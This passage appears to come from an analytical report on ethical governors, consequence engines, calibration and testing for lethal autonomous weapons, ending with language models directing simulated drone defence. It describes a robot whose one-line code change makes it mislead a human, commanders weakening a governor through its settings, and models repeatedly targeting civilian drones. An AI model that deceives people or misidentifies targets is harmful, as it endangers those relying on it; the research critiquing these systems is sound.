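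In the first scenario, the drone found enemy soldiers attending a funeral in a cemetery. The attack software proposed to bomb them. The governor classified the cemetery as a cultural landmark, so it applied the prohibition and blocked the attack.

Many people would welcome this result, but the rule that produced it depends on the place, so it would not have applied if the soldiers had been burying their comrade in an open field. The rule also seems broader than the law, which protects the cultural site itself but not every fighter near it.

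The second scenario put an enemy convoy between a hospital to the west, a crowded apartment building to the north and a parked taxi to the south. No rule prohibited attacking the convoy, and the order to engage convoys obligated the system to attack it. The software searched for a weapon release position and rejected those that would have damaged the hospital or the apartment building. It chose a position for a GBU-12 that spared both but might kill the people in the taxi, which the table allowed as low incidental harm.

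The program may have put the people in the taxi at risk only because of the order in which it tries weapons. In the team's invented data, a GBU-12 bomb had a 90% chance of destroying a small convoy and could hurt non-combatants up to 2,000 feet away. A Hellfire missile had a 20% chance and could hurt them up to 20 feet away. If the missiles' chances were independent, firing all four would have destroyed the convoy about 59% of the time (1 − 0.8^4), without harming the people in the taxi so long as it was more than 20 feet from the blasts. A commander might still have preferred the bomb, but the program never compared the two options. Lowering the chance of destroying a low-value target by 31 percentage points to spare a taxi full of people seems reasonable.

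Neither scenario tested how the governor handles uncertain or incorrect information, where it is most likely to fail. The drone had already identified its targets with confidence, so the team never tried the governor on a farmer with λ just above τ, or on a hospital missing from the map. Dennis and Fisher note that Arkin's team listed accurate identification "despite the fog of war" as a major assumption, and that the case studies supply the necessary information in advance. The demonstrations therefore show that the program applies its rules as written when its information is correct. Arkin later adapted the design for health care, where a governor monitors conversations between caregivers and patients with Parkinson's disease, who often lose control of their facial muscles and so seem cold or uninterested. It intervenes when it detects cues such as raised voices.

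### Simulating the consequences

A governor that can only block or adjust an attack is no help when the robot should do something else, such as shout a warning. Consequence engines are meant to fill this gap by simulating each action open to the robot, scoring the predicted results and choosing the action that scores best. *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* (Dennis, Fisher and Winfield, 2015) describes the first one, which Alan Winfield and two colleagues had built a year earlier.

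Winfield's robot was a small wheeled machine heading for a goal near a hole in the ground. Other robots played humans wandering towards the hole. The design scored each predicted outcome 0 if a person or robot stayed safe, 4 for a collision and 10 for falling in. If the humans were equally safe whatever the robot did, the robot avoided danger itself. Otherwise it chose the action with the best outcome for the humans, even if this meant risking a collision with one to make them turn away from the hole.

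In a laboratory test with a single hole, the robot saved the human every time when only one was at risk. With two at risk, it saved at least one in about 58% of runs and both in only 9%, depending on which moved first and whether the robot had time to reach them. The rules were the same in both cases, so the failures came from the situation and the robot's limited speed.

An armed robot could use the engine to compare shooting with milder options, as last resort requires, but predicting people is difficult. *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots* (Vanderelst and Winfield, 2016) describes a later version that guesses where someone is going from the direction they are moving, and assumes that they will go wherever the robot points. Those assumptions were safe in an arena of three metres by two and a half, where another robot played the human. At a checkpoint they could be fatal, since a frightened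 driver may speed up when signalled to stop. The engine also ran only about once a second, which would be slow for a robot watching a man raise a rifle.

Consequence engines of this kind do not guarantee success. Their designers can report how often the robot succeeded in trials, but those figures apply only to similar conditions.

### What formal proofs can guarantee

Testing covers only the situations the testers try. Model checking goes through every possible run of a program and checks whether a stated property always holds. Dennis and colleagues rebuilt Winfield's engine in a form that a model checker could handle, which meant reducing the world to a five-by-five grid with a hole in the middle.

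They proved that the robot always reached its goal. They could not prove that the humans never fell into the hole, because although the first human was always safe, the second fell in about 72% of the time. The robot always moved first to the far corner, the safe square nearest its goal, because of a quirk in how it chose between equally good squares. This left the hole between it and the second human. They did prove the narrower property that if the robot registered a human in danger and had a safe path to them, that human did not fall in.

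They then tested the engine separately from any environment. They gave it four unnamed actions, each with any combination of four bad outcomes, which makes 65,536 cases. In every case, the engine chose an action predicted to put a human in the hole only if all four actions were predicted to do so. This guarantee doesn't depend on the terrain, but it covers only predicted outcomes. If the simulator wrongly predicts that a human will stop at the edge, the human can fall in without violating the guarantee. The engine also looks just one action ahead, so it can lead the robot into a position from which every next move is bad, and it treats an outcome as equally serious in every context.

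The same research group had already tried the method on unmanned aircraft. In *Ethical Choice in Unforeseen Circumstances*, by Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, an agent called Ethan ranks ethical concerns by how bad it would be to violate them. If the aircraft's brakes fail as it lines up for take-off, turning left would risk damaging the aircraft and the runway lights, turning right would risk hitting a member of the airport staff, and going straight on would risk hitting an aircraft with people aboard. Ethan turns left, because it ranks damage to equipment as the least serious of these. Dennis and her colleagues verified that Ethan acts unethically only when no available plan is more ethical.

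This proof assumes that the aircraft operates only in civilian settings and that its designers know every context in advance. It also assumes that the agent's ordinary plans are already ethical, so the agent compares ethical costs only when those plans run out. Another program must then supply the emergency plans and correctly label the concerns that each one puts at risk. In the prototype, the researchers wrote these plans by hand for each scenario.

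The ranking also has to be right, because a proof that the agent obeys it would hold just as well if the order were reversed. The program printed in the paper lists the four ranks in the opposite order to the text. Under the paper's definition, the printed ranks would send the aircraft straight towards the one with people in it. The reversal is presumably a slip, because the agent did turn left.

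The natural property to prove about a lethal governor would be that it never releases a weapon while its own statements show that an active prohibition applies. That looks achievable, and a state should probably insist on it, because it would rule out a whole class of programming errors. For harder properties, it is less clear what counts as correct. Dennis and Fisher (2024) note that some dilemmas have no agreed solution, and argue that asking the people affected about their values does not guarantee that a system is correct.

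### Learned scores and written rules

Recent designs try to combine written rules, which people can read and check, with software that learns from examples or handles degrees of risk. Each design described here addresses a weak part of the governor, though none controls a weapon.

Dyoub and Lisi (2025), in *A Fuzzy Approach to the Specification, Verification and Validation*, check rules written in fuzzy logic for structural faults. In fuzzy logic, a statement such as "the risk is high" can be true to a degree between 0 and 1, so small changes in the facts need not flip the answer. Experts write rules that turn facts about a case into a level of risk, and the level of risk into a decision. Dyoub and Lisi convert these rules into a network, which a program can search for rules that contradict or repeat each other, form a circle, or can never take effect because another rule is missing. Their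 example is medical, but the check would suit a governor, since the rules of engagement change with each mission and a new order can easily contradict a standing one. The check would establish that the rules fit together, but not that they are right.

*Breaking Up with Normatively Monolithic Agency with GRACE* (Jahn, Muskalla and colleagues, 2026) presents a design, GRACE, that separates moral reasoning from the pursuit of goals. One module works out which kinds of action are permissible, a second chooses the most useful of these, and a guard blocks anything outside the limits. The first module uses reasons that stronger reasons can override, rather than fixed rules, and a human adviser corrects it case by case.

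The running example is a chatbot therapist. At first the program has a reason to protect private information, so when a patient writes that they are going to the park to hurt themselves, it keeps their location secret and does nothing. The adviser objects, and the program gains a reason to report foreseeable harm, which outranks privacy. Later the patient writes the same thing but asks the program not to intervene, so the reason to report conflicts with a reason to respect the patient's wishes. Neither reason outranks the other, so the module that pursues goals makes the choice.

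This last step would be a bad default for a weapon, because the module that pursues goals is designed to complete the mission. An armed version should hold fire when reasons conflict. Learning from corrections is also less attractive when the first mistake kills someone, although an adviser could correct many mistakes in simulation beforehand. Jahn and colleagues have tried parts of GRACE in two small implementations and are still building the full system. They expect the separation to support formal guarantees but acknowledge that in some settings the guard's check may be "probabilistic at best".

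A learned risk score is the main element of Aueawatthanaphisut and Aueawatthanaphisut (2026), in *A Real-Time Neuro-Symbolic Ethical Governor for Safe Decision Control*. Their governor reads a written description of a task for a robot arm and calculates

*R* = 0.6*p* + 0.2*U* + 0.2*V*

where *p* is the estimated probability that the task is unsafe, *U* is the model's uncertainty and *V* is the variance of its probabilities. If *R* reaches a threshold, the arm moves to a safe position instead.

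The formula is no more cautious than a simple limit on *p*. The model sorts tasks into only two classes, safe and unsafe, so *p* alone determines both *U* and *V*, and *R* always rises when *p* does. Any limit on *R* is therefore equivalent to a limit on *p*. For example, a limit of 0.5 on *R* is the same as a limit of roughly 0.7 on *p*. The formula would add caution only if its measure of uncertainty came from another source, such as a second sensor or a warning that the case is unlike anything in the training data.

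The model classified about 73% of 2,782 new descriptions correctly. It passed 419 of the 1,285 unacceptable ones, or about a third, and wrongly stopped more than a fifth of the acceptable ones. Its errors on new examples also grew worse as training went on, a sign that it was memorising. The descriptions were sentences about everyday conduct, so even a much better score would be weak evidence of how well the model could judge what a camera sees. The paper proves no guarantee about the filter but calls it conservative, which is hard to reconcile with its passing a larger share of the unacceptable descriptions than it stopped of the acceptable ones.

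*Mechanical Conscience*, by contrast, is mostly proofs. Batzorig, Ganbold and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanical Conscience*, place a filter after the robot's ordinary controller. It picks the action *u* that minimises

(*u* − *u*₀)² + *ηΨ*(*u*)

where *u*₀ is the action the controller wanted, *Ψ* measures how badly an action violates the rules, and *η* sets the weight of the rules. They prove that *Ψ* is zero exactly when every rule is satisfied, and that a best action always exists if the range of possible actions is bounded and closed and the rules vary smoothly. They also prove that giving the rules more weight when planning ahead never increases the total violation expected. All this assumes that someone has already written each rule as a mathematical function.

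The proofs do not show that the chosen action obeys the rules. Suppose the speed limit is 5 km/h and the controller proposes 10. With *η* at 4, the best action under the formula is 8 km/h, which is still too fast. The robot keeps to the limit only once *η* reaches 10. Such a compromise suits driving, but a decision to shoot someone cannot be partly corrected, so a weapon needs Arkin's outright veto.

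A simulation of four robots crossing a shared space offers a more useful lesson for armed robots. Without the filter, the robots came too close to each other in 18.7% of time steps. Applying rules to each robot separately reduced this only to 17.9%. Adding rules about pairs of robots and the whole group cut it to 2.4%, while the share of completed tasks fell from 96.4% to 91.5%. The result supports giving a fleet of armed robots a shared limit on incidental harm as well as a limit for each robot. Batzorig and colleagues also keep a running total of violations that an overseer can read, but they have not worked out how the robots should share responsibility for the group's rules.

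### Rules that conflict or run out

Rules written separately will sometimes contradict each other. According to Nallur, the first governors built on formal logic had trouble giving guarantees even with simple contradictions. A designer also has to choose the rules beforehand, so the machine may meet a situation that none of them covers.

Conflicts between rules are less of a problem for a governor that restrains force than for ethical software in general. Holding fire satisfies every prohibition on attack, so these prohibitions can never conflict with each other. When a prohibition conflicts with an obligation, Arkin's governor always follows the prohibition. The hard case is a robot that guards people, where holding fire may let an attacker kill them. Ethan's approach of choosing the least bad plan would handle that case better, but it needs a complete and correct ranking. For a weapon,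 the veto seems safer despite the risk to the people being guarded, because a conflict between rules cannot cause a wrongful attack, though a missing or badly drafted rule still can.

Gaps in the rules are harder to handle. It helps that the governor requires an obligation before the robot can use force, so by default the robot does nothing in a situation nobody foresaw. But orders tend to be broad. An order to engage enemy convoys covers a convoy carrying prisoners of war, and only a prohibition that someone remembered to write would stop the attack. Narrow orders are therefore at least as important as a long list of prohibitions.

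Englert, Siebert and Ziegler (2014) argue in *Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics with Consequences to Lethal Autonomous Weapons* that some limits on machine ethics are permanent. They start from the halting problem, which shows that no program can tell, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. If such a checker existed, someone could write a program that ran the checker on itself and then did the opposite of what the checker predicted, so the checker would be wrong. In their moral version of the problem, terrorists have tampered with the software of self-driving cars, and a drone lands on suspicious vehicles to read their code. The drone must use deadly force if the code is malicious and must not if it is harmless. A right answer exists and the drone has all the information, but no algorithm can choose correctly in every case.

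The theorem is correct, but it is a weaker objection to a governor than it sounds. It rules out a program that always attacks malicious cars and never attacks harmless ones. A program that holds fire unless it can prove the car's code malicious would never attack a harmless car, but it would let some malicious ones go. A governor should err in that direction anyway. Englert and colleagues concede that the impossible cases may be rare and artificial, and they do not claim that a human would do better. Their more practical worry is that a government might cite the theorem to excuse a massacre as a provably unavoidable exception.

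The governor's table avoids the difficulty of coding proportionality by leaving the judgement to people. This works for targets whose value they know beforehand, but only if the labels become numbers and level 5 has a ceiling. Nallur thinks that distinguishing military from civilian objects is also fundamentally hard to express as constraints. The governor has no table for this distinction and treats the perception system's answer as given.

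### What the governor doesn't know

Every rule in the governor works on statements that other software produces. In a 2018 survey, Dennis and Fisher found that existing ethical programs either produced these statements in very simple ways or received them ready-made. They described combining different kinds of evidence as particularly under-explored. Apart from possible errors in λ, two features of the governor's design make this weakness worse, and designers could fix both.

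The first problem is that once λ passes τ, the program records only that the target has been identified. Later steps treat a 91% identification exactly like a 99.9% one, so the harm estimate can't include the expected deaths from misidentification. Passing λ to the harm estimate would correct this with very little extra computation.

The other problem is that the governor treats missing information as permission. A prohibition on attacks near hospitals applies only if the list of statements includes a hospital. If the map is out of date, or a clinic moved into a school last week, the governor finds nothing to prohibit. Ethan likewise concludes that all is well whenever it has no record that the brakes have failed. That may be tolerable for a taxiing aircraft, but in a weapon each prohibition should be marked true, false or unknown, and "unknown" should block the attack just as "true" does.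 The robot would then need evidence that someone had recently checked the area for hospitals. It would fire much less often in places that nobody had surveyed, which seems right.

Defenders of the governor can reply, correctly, that bad inputs mislead a weapon without one just as badly. Since the governor only blocks or adjusts attacks proposed by other software, adding it to a given weapon on a given mission should rarely make things worse. Rules written as constraints have the further advantages, described by Nallur, of setting hard limits and letting the program report which one stopped an attack. The danger is that a commander who trusts the governor may send the weapon on missions he would otherwise have ruled out, such as into a town, where its inputs are worst.

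### Who can change the rules

Vanderelst and Winfield set out to show how little an ethical robot differs from a harmful one. They used two humanoid robots about 60 centimetres tall. One played a human who had to choose between two buttons without knowing which was correct. The other knew, and it waved its arms to point out the correct button whenever the human headed for the wrong one. Its program scored each possible action by how well the human would end up.

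They then changed one line of the program and left the rest the same, including the part that predicted what the human would do. When the score counted the robot's own result instead of the human's, the robot went for the correct button itself and ignored her. When they put a minus sign in front of the human's score, the robot pointed her to the wrong button whenever she was approaching the right one. In *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents* (2019), Winfield calls such code a "single point of vulnerability" for hackers, and Nallur adds that a typing error could have the same effect.

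They conclude that engineering cannot prevent this and that regulation backed by law is needed. They consider making each robot confirm its rules with a secure server before running, but think this is unlikely to deter a determined designer or hacker. A weapon that had to work without a radio link also could not rely on a server.

Their argument applies more strongly to consequence engines than to governors. A consequence engine adds the ability to predict how people will react, which someone can use against them. A governor adds no such ability, so removing it leaves the state with a weapon that is still dangerous, but no more so than if it had never had a governor.

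Arkin's design requires permission from two people to change the rules that encode the law of armed conflict, but a commander who wants more attacks doesn't need to change them. The rules of engagement are new for each mission, and each rule has a switch that allows operator overrides. The commander could also lower τ, or give every target a military necessity of 5. These are all intended settings, and together they could make the governor almost meaningless without any change to the code the engineers verified. The settings therefore need at least as much protection as the code, perhaps through a second signature and fixed bounds.

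Englert and colleagues would prefer that nobody develop these weapons, but they recommend two safeguards in case somebody does. Manufacturers should have to supply a computer-checkable proof that the software meets its specification. Each machine should also keep a log, like an aircraft's flight recorder, and sign every entry with a secret key built into its hardware so that any later alteration can be detected. If the log included the settings, it would show, for example, that someone had lowered τ from 99% to 80% an hour before a strike. The log would not prevent that strike, and it would deter the next one only if someone outside the unit had the right to read it.

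## Whether the machine's probability estimates can be trusted

Arkin's governor and the rule *p* ≥ *c* both compare a certainty with a threshold, so neither works as intended if the certainty is wrong. Suppose a machine is right only 70% of the time when it reports 95% certainty. If a state set *c* at 90% to allow at most one wrongful attack in ten, three in ten of the attacks made at that reported certainty would still be wrongful.

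### From a score to a probability

An image classifier typically gives each possible label a raw score. A formula called softmax then turns the raw scores into positive numbers that add up to 1. With only two labels, the number for "combatant" is

1 / (1 + e^(−*d*))

where *d* is the amount by which its raw score exceeds the score for "civilian". A lead of 3 gives 95%, and a lead of 6 gives 99.8%. These numbers look like probabilities, but nothing in the formula ties them to how often the classifier is right. During training, a large network can keep improving its marks by widening the lead on images it already classifies correctly, so its scores often end up too high. Engineers call such a classifier overconfident.

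To measure calibration, testers sort detections into bins by score. For each bin, they find the gap between the average score and the percentage of detections that were correct. They then average the gaps, weighting each by the number of detections in its bin. *Query2Uncertainty* (Beemelmanns, Nekrasov and colleagues, 2026) uses this measure, called the expected calibration error, for the detectors in self-driving cars. Suppose one bin has 600 detections with an average score of 95%, and 90% of them are correct. Another has 400 detections with an average score of 70%, and 60% of them are correct. The gaps are 5 and 10 points, so the calibration error is 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 10, or 7 points.

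A low calibration error doesn't make a classifier useful. *Beyond Accuracy* (Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues, 2026) points out that a program could achieve one by giving every input the base rate. In a town where 2% of people are fighters, it would give everyone a 2% probability of being a fighter. Because calibration error is an average, it can also hide errors in the detections on which a weapon would fire. If 1% of detections score above 95% and only half of those are correct, they add about half a percentage point to the calibration error. But they are the only detections on which a machine with a 95% threshold would fire. A military buyer should therefore ask what share of the detections above *c* were correct, rather than rely only on the overall error.

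Engineers can correct scores after training. The most common method, temperature scaling, divides every raw score by one number, chosen using labelled images that the network has not seen. Dividing by 2 cuts one label's lead over the other from 3 to 1.5, which lowers its score from 95% to 82% without changing the order of the labels. Another method, isotonic regression, fits a rising curve from the scores to the observed share of correct answers. Both methods need little computation and often work well on images like the ones used to fit them.

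Measured calibration also depends on what testers count as a correct detection. *Correctness Metric Matters* (Zhang and Su, 2026) studied the detection of people in infrared images taken by drones 60 to 130 metres up, where a person fills less than 0.1% of the picture. Testers usually accept a detection if the detector's box overlaps the true one enough. For a person 4 pixels wide and 12 tall, a box that is two pixels off sideways and one vertically fails this test, even though it is clearly on the person. When Zhang and Su trained a detector to match its confidence to the overlap, its calibration got worse, with the error rising from 0.069 to 0.076 in the scenes where people stood out least. Scoring boxes by their distance from the true box avoided the problem.

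This problem is harder for a weapon, because the label it needs, "lawful target", depends on more than an image shows. *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (2026) treats disputed labels as a separate source of calibration error that the usual corrections don't address. If two officers would label the same man differently, the share of the machine's answers counted as correct depends on which officer labelled the test images.

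### When conditions change

A correction fitted to one set of images applies the same adjustment to every later image. Lehmann and colleagues tested how calibration changes when the view gets worse. They added a simple classifier to each of 16 image encoders, which are networks that convert a picture into numerical features, and ran them on satellite and aerial images with simulated cloud and other disturbances. On two of the datasets, encoders trained on satellite or aerial imagery and encoders trained on ordinary photographs both had calibration errors of about 0.02 when the images were clean. Under heavy cloud, the error rose to 0.25 for the encoders trained on ordinary photographs and 0.44 for those trained on satellite or aerial imagery, so training on the relevant kind of image had made the overconfidence worse.

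Neither temperature scaling nor averaging several models fixed this. A third method roughly halved the error under severe cloud but tripled it on clean images. The researchers used land-use datasets and left the encoders unchanged, so a purpose-built military system might do better. But they checked 152 papers that introduced models of this kind and found that none reported calibration, so a buyer would have had little chance of noticing the problem.

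Even a change of background can affect the detector's confidence. Zhang and Su cut people out of drone images and pasted them unaltered onto other backgrounds. Confidence rose by an average of 15 points for 44 people moved from scenes where people stood out poorly to scenes where they stood out well, and fell by an average of 11 points for 36 people moved the other way. (Both figures exclude the effect of the pasting itself.) Some of this is reasonable, since people are easier to see against some backgrounds, but a man who scores 85% on one side of a road could pass a 90% threshold on the other. The samples are small, and the experiment measured the software's confidence in detecting a person, a much easier task than judging whether that person is a fighter.

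In *Occlusion Robustness of CLIP for Military Vehicle Classification*, van Woerden, Burghouts and colleagues (2025) at TNO, a Dutch research organisation, collected about 50 photographs of each of 18 types of military vehicle and covered them with growing amounts of simulated rain, snow and other obstructions. Retraining the last layer of one model on military pictures raised its accuracy on clean photographs from 56% to 88%. Their robustness measure, which is average accuracy across all levels of obstruction as a share of clean accuracy, fell from 54% to 36% for snow. Multiplying this share by clean accuracy gives an average accuracy in snow of about 30% before retraining and 32% after, so retraining barely helped in snow. If the retrained model's confidence had been fitted to its accuracy on clean photographs, it would have been far too high in snow.

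Alblas, Liezenga and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Benchmarks*, ran a classifier on 289 images of vehicles cut from three public videos of the war in Ukraine. It was right 81% of the time on the first video, 45% on the second and 88% on the third. They attribute the differences to video quality. They measured accuracy rather than calibration, but a correction fitted to the first and third videos would probably have left the classifier's confidence scores on the second far too high.

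New terrain has a similar effect. Lekhak, Pulakurthi and colleagues (2026), in *SULAND_v2*, describe an earlier landmine detector whose accuracy fell from 99.3% on partly familiar test data to 71.5% on data that its developers had withheld completely. They then compared 35 detector configurations trained on images from Italy. The configuration that did best on other Italian images was not the best on images from the United States, where even the best one found only about two-thirds of the mines. *Cross-Dataset Transfer and Unknown-Class Detection in Imbalanced SAR Ship Classification* (2026) found similarly that, with radar images of ships, accuracy on familiar data did not predict accuracy on other datasets, and neither measure predicted whether the software would notice a type of ship it had never seen. Noticing unfamiliar types matters a lot for a weapon, because it will sooner or later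 encounter an object that fits none of its categories.

A new setting doesn't always make a machine fire too much. The survey *Generalization Under Scrutiny* (2026) notes that confidence can also be too low there. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) concludes from earlier work that a detector in unfamiliar conditions errs mainly by missing things, and that recalibration can correct its confidence even though its accuracy still falls. Missing a tank is usually the safer error, but missing a woman standing next to it is dangerous because the machine will leave her out of *h*, the expected harm to bystanders.

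Some methods reduce the error in a detector's confidence estimates. Beemelmanns and colleagues measured how closely each detected object resembled those in the training data and adjusted the confidence correction accordingly. On driving data, this beat the standard corrections in both familiar and changed conditions. Zhang and Su altered the brightness of their training images block by block so that the detector could not rely on the match between a person and the surroundings. The calibration error in the hardest scenes fell from 0.073 to 0.049, with hardly any loss of accuracy. Neither method helps much when an object looks familiar but is something else, and an enemy who uses deception will try to present such objects.

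### Holding fire when unsure

A certainty threshold already makes the machine abstain when its certainty is too low, but the threshold relies on the same confidence scores. In the tests by Lehmann and colleagues, average accuracy at the heaviest level of cloud was 15%, yet the programs still answered almost every time under a rule to abstain when their confidence was low.

Conformal prediction is a more careful method. It replaces a single answer with a list of labels and guarantees how often the list will include the true one. Chenni, Rathinam and Aouada (2026), in *Domain-Aware Conformal Prediction for Trustworthy Spacecraft Pose Estimation under Sim-to-Real Shift*, set out the procedure, which for a classifier could run as follows:

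1. Take *n* labelled images that the classifier has not trained on. For each, record how badly the true label fits, for instance 1 minus its softmax number.
2. Choose an acceptable error rate, *α*. Sort the misfits from smallest to largest and take number (*n* + 1)(1 − *α*), rounded up, as the cut-off. With 99 images and an *α* of 10%, this is the 90th.
3. For a new image, list every label whose misfit does not exceed the cut-off.

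The list will contain the true label at least 90% of the time even if the classifier is poor, though a poor classifier will produce longer lists. This holds if the new image comes from the same source as the other 99, because its misfit is then equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, and 90 of those places fall within the cut-off. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) explains how a system can use the list to decide when to abstain, deferring whenever the list is empty or too long. A weapon could fire only when "combatant" was the sole label on the list.

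The guarantee covers all images together, so it doesn't limit the share of civilians among the people the software would fire at. Suppose *α* is 5% and, in the town with 20 fighters and 980 civilians, the software lists only "combatant" for 40 of the civilians and gets everyone else right. It is correct for 96% of people, which meets the guarantee, but two-thirds of the people it would fire at are civilians. *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (2025) shows on medical images that the guarantee doesn't hold for each class separately and that it fails when the mix of classes changes.

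Designers can avoid this problem by setting the cut-off from images of civilians alone. The method then limits the share of civilians whose list of possible labels leaves out "civilian", however many fighters are in the area. A limit of 0.1% requires at least 999 images of civilians, because with fewer the ranking is too short to include the place where the cut-off must fall. This seems the most useful form of the method for a weapon, although the civilians in the sample must still resemble those the machine will meet.

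Every version of the guarantee assumes that resemblance. Statisticians call it exchangeability, meaning that the new case could have swapped places with any of the old ones without changing the odds. Chenni and colleagues tested what happens without it, using software that estimates a spacecraft's position and orientation and draws a region that should contain the true answer. They set the cut-off on computer-generated images, then tried photographs of a model in a laboratory. Regions meant to contain the true answer 90% of the time did so 80% of the time under soft light and 66% under a harsh lamp. With a 70% target, the figures were 10% and 1.5%. With an 80% target, the software gave a normal-looking region that excluded the true answer for about 41% of the photographs, without warning the user. Oddly, it met a 95% target under both lights, so an engineer who had checked only that setting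 would have thought the method was sound.

Chenni and colleagues fixed most of this by using other software to make the computer-generated images look like the photographs before setting the cut-off. Coverage at the 90% setting rose to between 92% and 94%, and unnoticed failures fell to at most 3.3% across the settings they tabulated. In the examples they show, the regions grew to about eight to ten times their former radius, which for a weapon would mean holding fire far more often. The fix restores coverage but not the formal guarantee. It also needs real images from the place of use, although nobody has to label them. An army could collect such images over a front that has hardly moved for a year, but would have none for a city it was about to enter.

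*Multi-source conformal prediction* (2026) tests a method designed for data from varied sources on satellite images from five world regions. For each image, the method lists possible land uses, and the list is meant to include the correct one 90% of the time. It did so 88.6% of the time overall, and less often in Asia and Europe than in the other regions. The typical list contained seven of the 62 possible land uses. That may be good enough for mapping, but a weapon allowed to fire only when the list contained a single label would rarely have fired.

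How often a machine should abstain depends on the consequences of abstaining. The simplest scheme, Chow's rule, assigns a fixed penalty to each abstention, and designers would have to set that penalty separately for each kind of weapon.

### What testing can show

If a machine fails with probability *q* on each trial, the chance that it gets through *n* independent trials without a failure is (1 − *q*)^*n*. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest failure rate that a clean record leaves plausible. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, so for small *q* the answer is about 3/*n*. Any failures during the test raise the bound:

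| Failures in the test | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Trials needed to rule out 1% | Trials needed to rule out 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/*n* | 300 | 3,000 |
| 1 | 4.7/*n* | 475 | 4,750 |
| 2 | 6.3/*n* | 630 | 6,300 |

The three thousand trials must test whether the machine leaves civilians alone, because testing it on more tanks doesn't measure how often it would wrongly attack them. In the town of 1,000 people, a 99% threshold required a false-alarm rate near 0.02%. Confirming that rate would take trials with about 15,000 civilians and no false alarms.

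The trials also have to be independent. Three thousand frames of the same ten people walking across a field are closer to ten trials than to 3,000. The 289 vehicle images in the study by Alblas and colleagues come from three videos, and accuracy depended heavily on the video. If each video counted as one trial, three trials without an error would show only that the failure rate was below 63%.

A clean test record applies only to conditions like those of the test, as the landmine detector's fall to 71.5% shows. Alblas and colleagues note that nobody can try every possible image, so testers have to look for the conditions that cause failures. They used a vision-language model, which relates pictures to words, to group test images by what they had in common. It identified disturbances that the researchers had added to photographs of dogs. It sorted images of military vehicles by their surroundings,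 but its descriptions of different groups overlapped. The researchers don't consider it ready to replace human testers.

Test data can also be wrong. Lekhak and colleagues audited a public set of landmine images and found missing mines, misplaced boxes and, in the American part, swapped labels for the two mine types. Correcting the swap alone raised one family of detectors' scores on that part by about 25 points. The swap had made the detectors look worse than they were, but other errors could just as easily make them look better.

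Test results may also stop applying when the weapon or its targets change. *Technical Risks of (Lethal) Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Colijn and Podar, 2025) gives the example of an army that changes its uniforms, after which software trained on the old ones may no longer recognise its soldiers. A software update can have the same effect, because the retrained network may fail on images the old one handled correctly. Repeating the earlier tests would catch some of these new errors. But if engineers adjust the network until it passes those particular tests, a result with no failures no longer supports the 3/*n* bound, and they need fresh trials. Trumbull adds in Articles of War that a weapon that keeps learning after activation may change its behaviour without human input. Its test record would then apply only to an earlier version. The same problem affects the legal reviews that states conduct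 before fielding a weapon.

The bound also fails against an enemy, because it assumes that failures occur by chance. An enemy who finds a disguise that works will keep using it, so a failure that occurred once in 3,000 trials could become the usual case within a week.

The best available evidence would probably come from flying the system unarmed over the area where it would operate and recording what it would have attacked. This would test it on the people and terrain it would actually face, and a mistake would kill nobody. Someone would still have to find out who each person was, which is slow and sometimes impossible, and the results would cover only the weather and season of the flights.

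### How misidentifications happen

In April 1994, two US F-15 fighters over northern Iraq mistook two American Black Hawk helicopters for Iraqi Hinds and shot them down, killing all 26 people aboard. A controller on a radar plane had cleared the helicopters to enter the area, but another controller on the same plane, who was talking to the fighters, didn't know. According to Technology and Society's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2019), an essay by a robotics professor and former US Navy fighter pilot, one investigation counted 130 human errors behind the accident. A better camera would have helped the pilots, and so would a message from one controller to the other.

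In May 1999, a satellite-guided American bomb hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade instead of a Yugoslav supply warehouse about 500 yards away, killing three journalists. Faulty maps had contributed to the wrong coordinates, and the review missed the error. The bomb flew accurately to the coordinates it was given, so no confidence score inside the weapon would have revealed the problem. A camera that checked the building against a description of the warehouse might have revealed it.

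Automation played a larger part in March 2003, when a US Patriot air-defence battery shot down a British Tornado jet near the Kuwaiti border, killing both crew members. The Patriot's computer had classified the jet as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. The jet met the criteria for that class, but the British inquiry found that they were too broad and that the Tornado's identification signal had probably failed. Calibration tests using only missiles would not have exposed this error, because it appears only when the tests include friendly aircraft.

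These cases show that people misidentify targets too. The essay in *Technology and Society* argues that an autonomous weapon should have to be proven significantly better than people in similar circumstances, and that if it is, armies have an obligation to use it. According to the essay, autonomous weapons already meet this standard for fixed, well-mapped targets, which a Tomahawk cruise missile hits more accurately than a pilot, but are far from meeting it for moving ones. Vision software has improved a great deal since 2019, but the 45% accuracy on one of the Ukrainian videos suggests that moving targets remain difficult.

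Comparing the machine with soldiers requires a human error rate, and few usable ones exist. A count of 130 errors in one accident is not a rate, since nobody knows how many helicopters pilots identified correctly under the same pressure. A fair test would show soldiers and software the same scenes and give them the same time to decide. If soldiers wrongly attacked in 1% of cases and the machine in 0.5%, the test would need about 4,700 trials of each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual level of statistical significance. Until someone runs such tests, there is little evidence that the machine is better or worse than a soldier in the cases that matter most.

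### Language models in simulated conflicts

Researchers have also begun to let large language models, the technology behind chatbots, control the use of force in simulations. In *Engagement-Aware Agentic Pursuit-Evasion*, Acharya, Goyette and colleagues (2026) had three small models direct four drones defending an area. Each approaching object had a 70% chance of being an attack drone, a 15% chance of being a bird and a 15% chance of being a civilian drone, and the model saw a photograph of it. The models almost never sent drones after birds, but all three repeatedly sent them after civilian drones. Gemini 2.5 Flash did so 134 times in 80 games and stopped the fewest attack drones.

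The figure of 134 can't be read as an error rate, because it must include repeated orders against the same drone, or several defenders sent at once. Given the odds in the design, we would expect only about 25 civilian drones in 80 games. The simulation was easier than reality in that the photographs didn't depend on distance, angle or sensor noise, but harder in that the researchers had deliberately chosen civilian drones that resembled the attackers. They describe it as a benchmark for planning, not a deployable system.

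Stronger models may do better. *Consensus Within, Competition Between* (2026), another simulation of perimeter defence, gives examples in which a low-cost model labelled a civilian camera drone "the primary threat", while a near-frontier model correctly identified the same drone and recommended against spending a defender on it. The low-cost model's explanation cited how soon the drone would arrive but not what it looked like. A few examples can't show how often this happens, but they are relevant to small armed drones, which may have room only for a small model.

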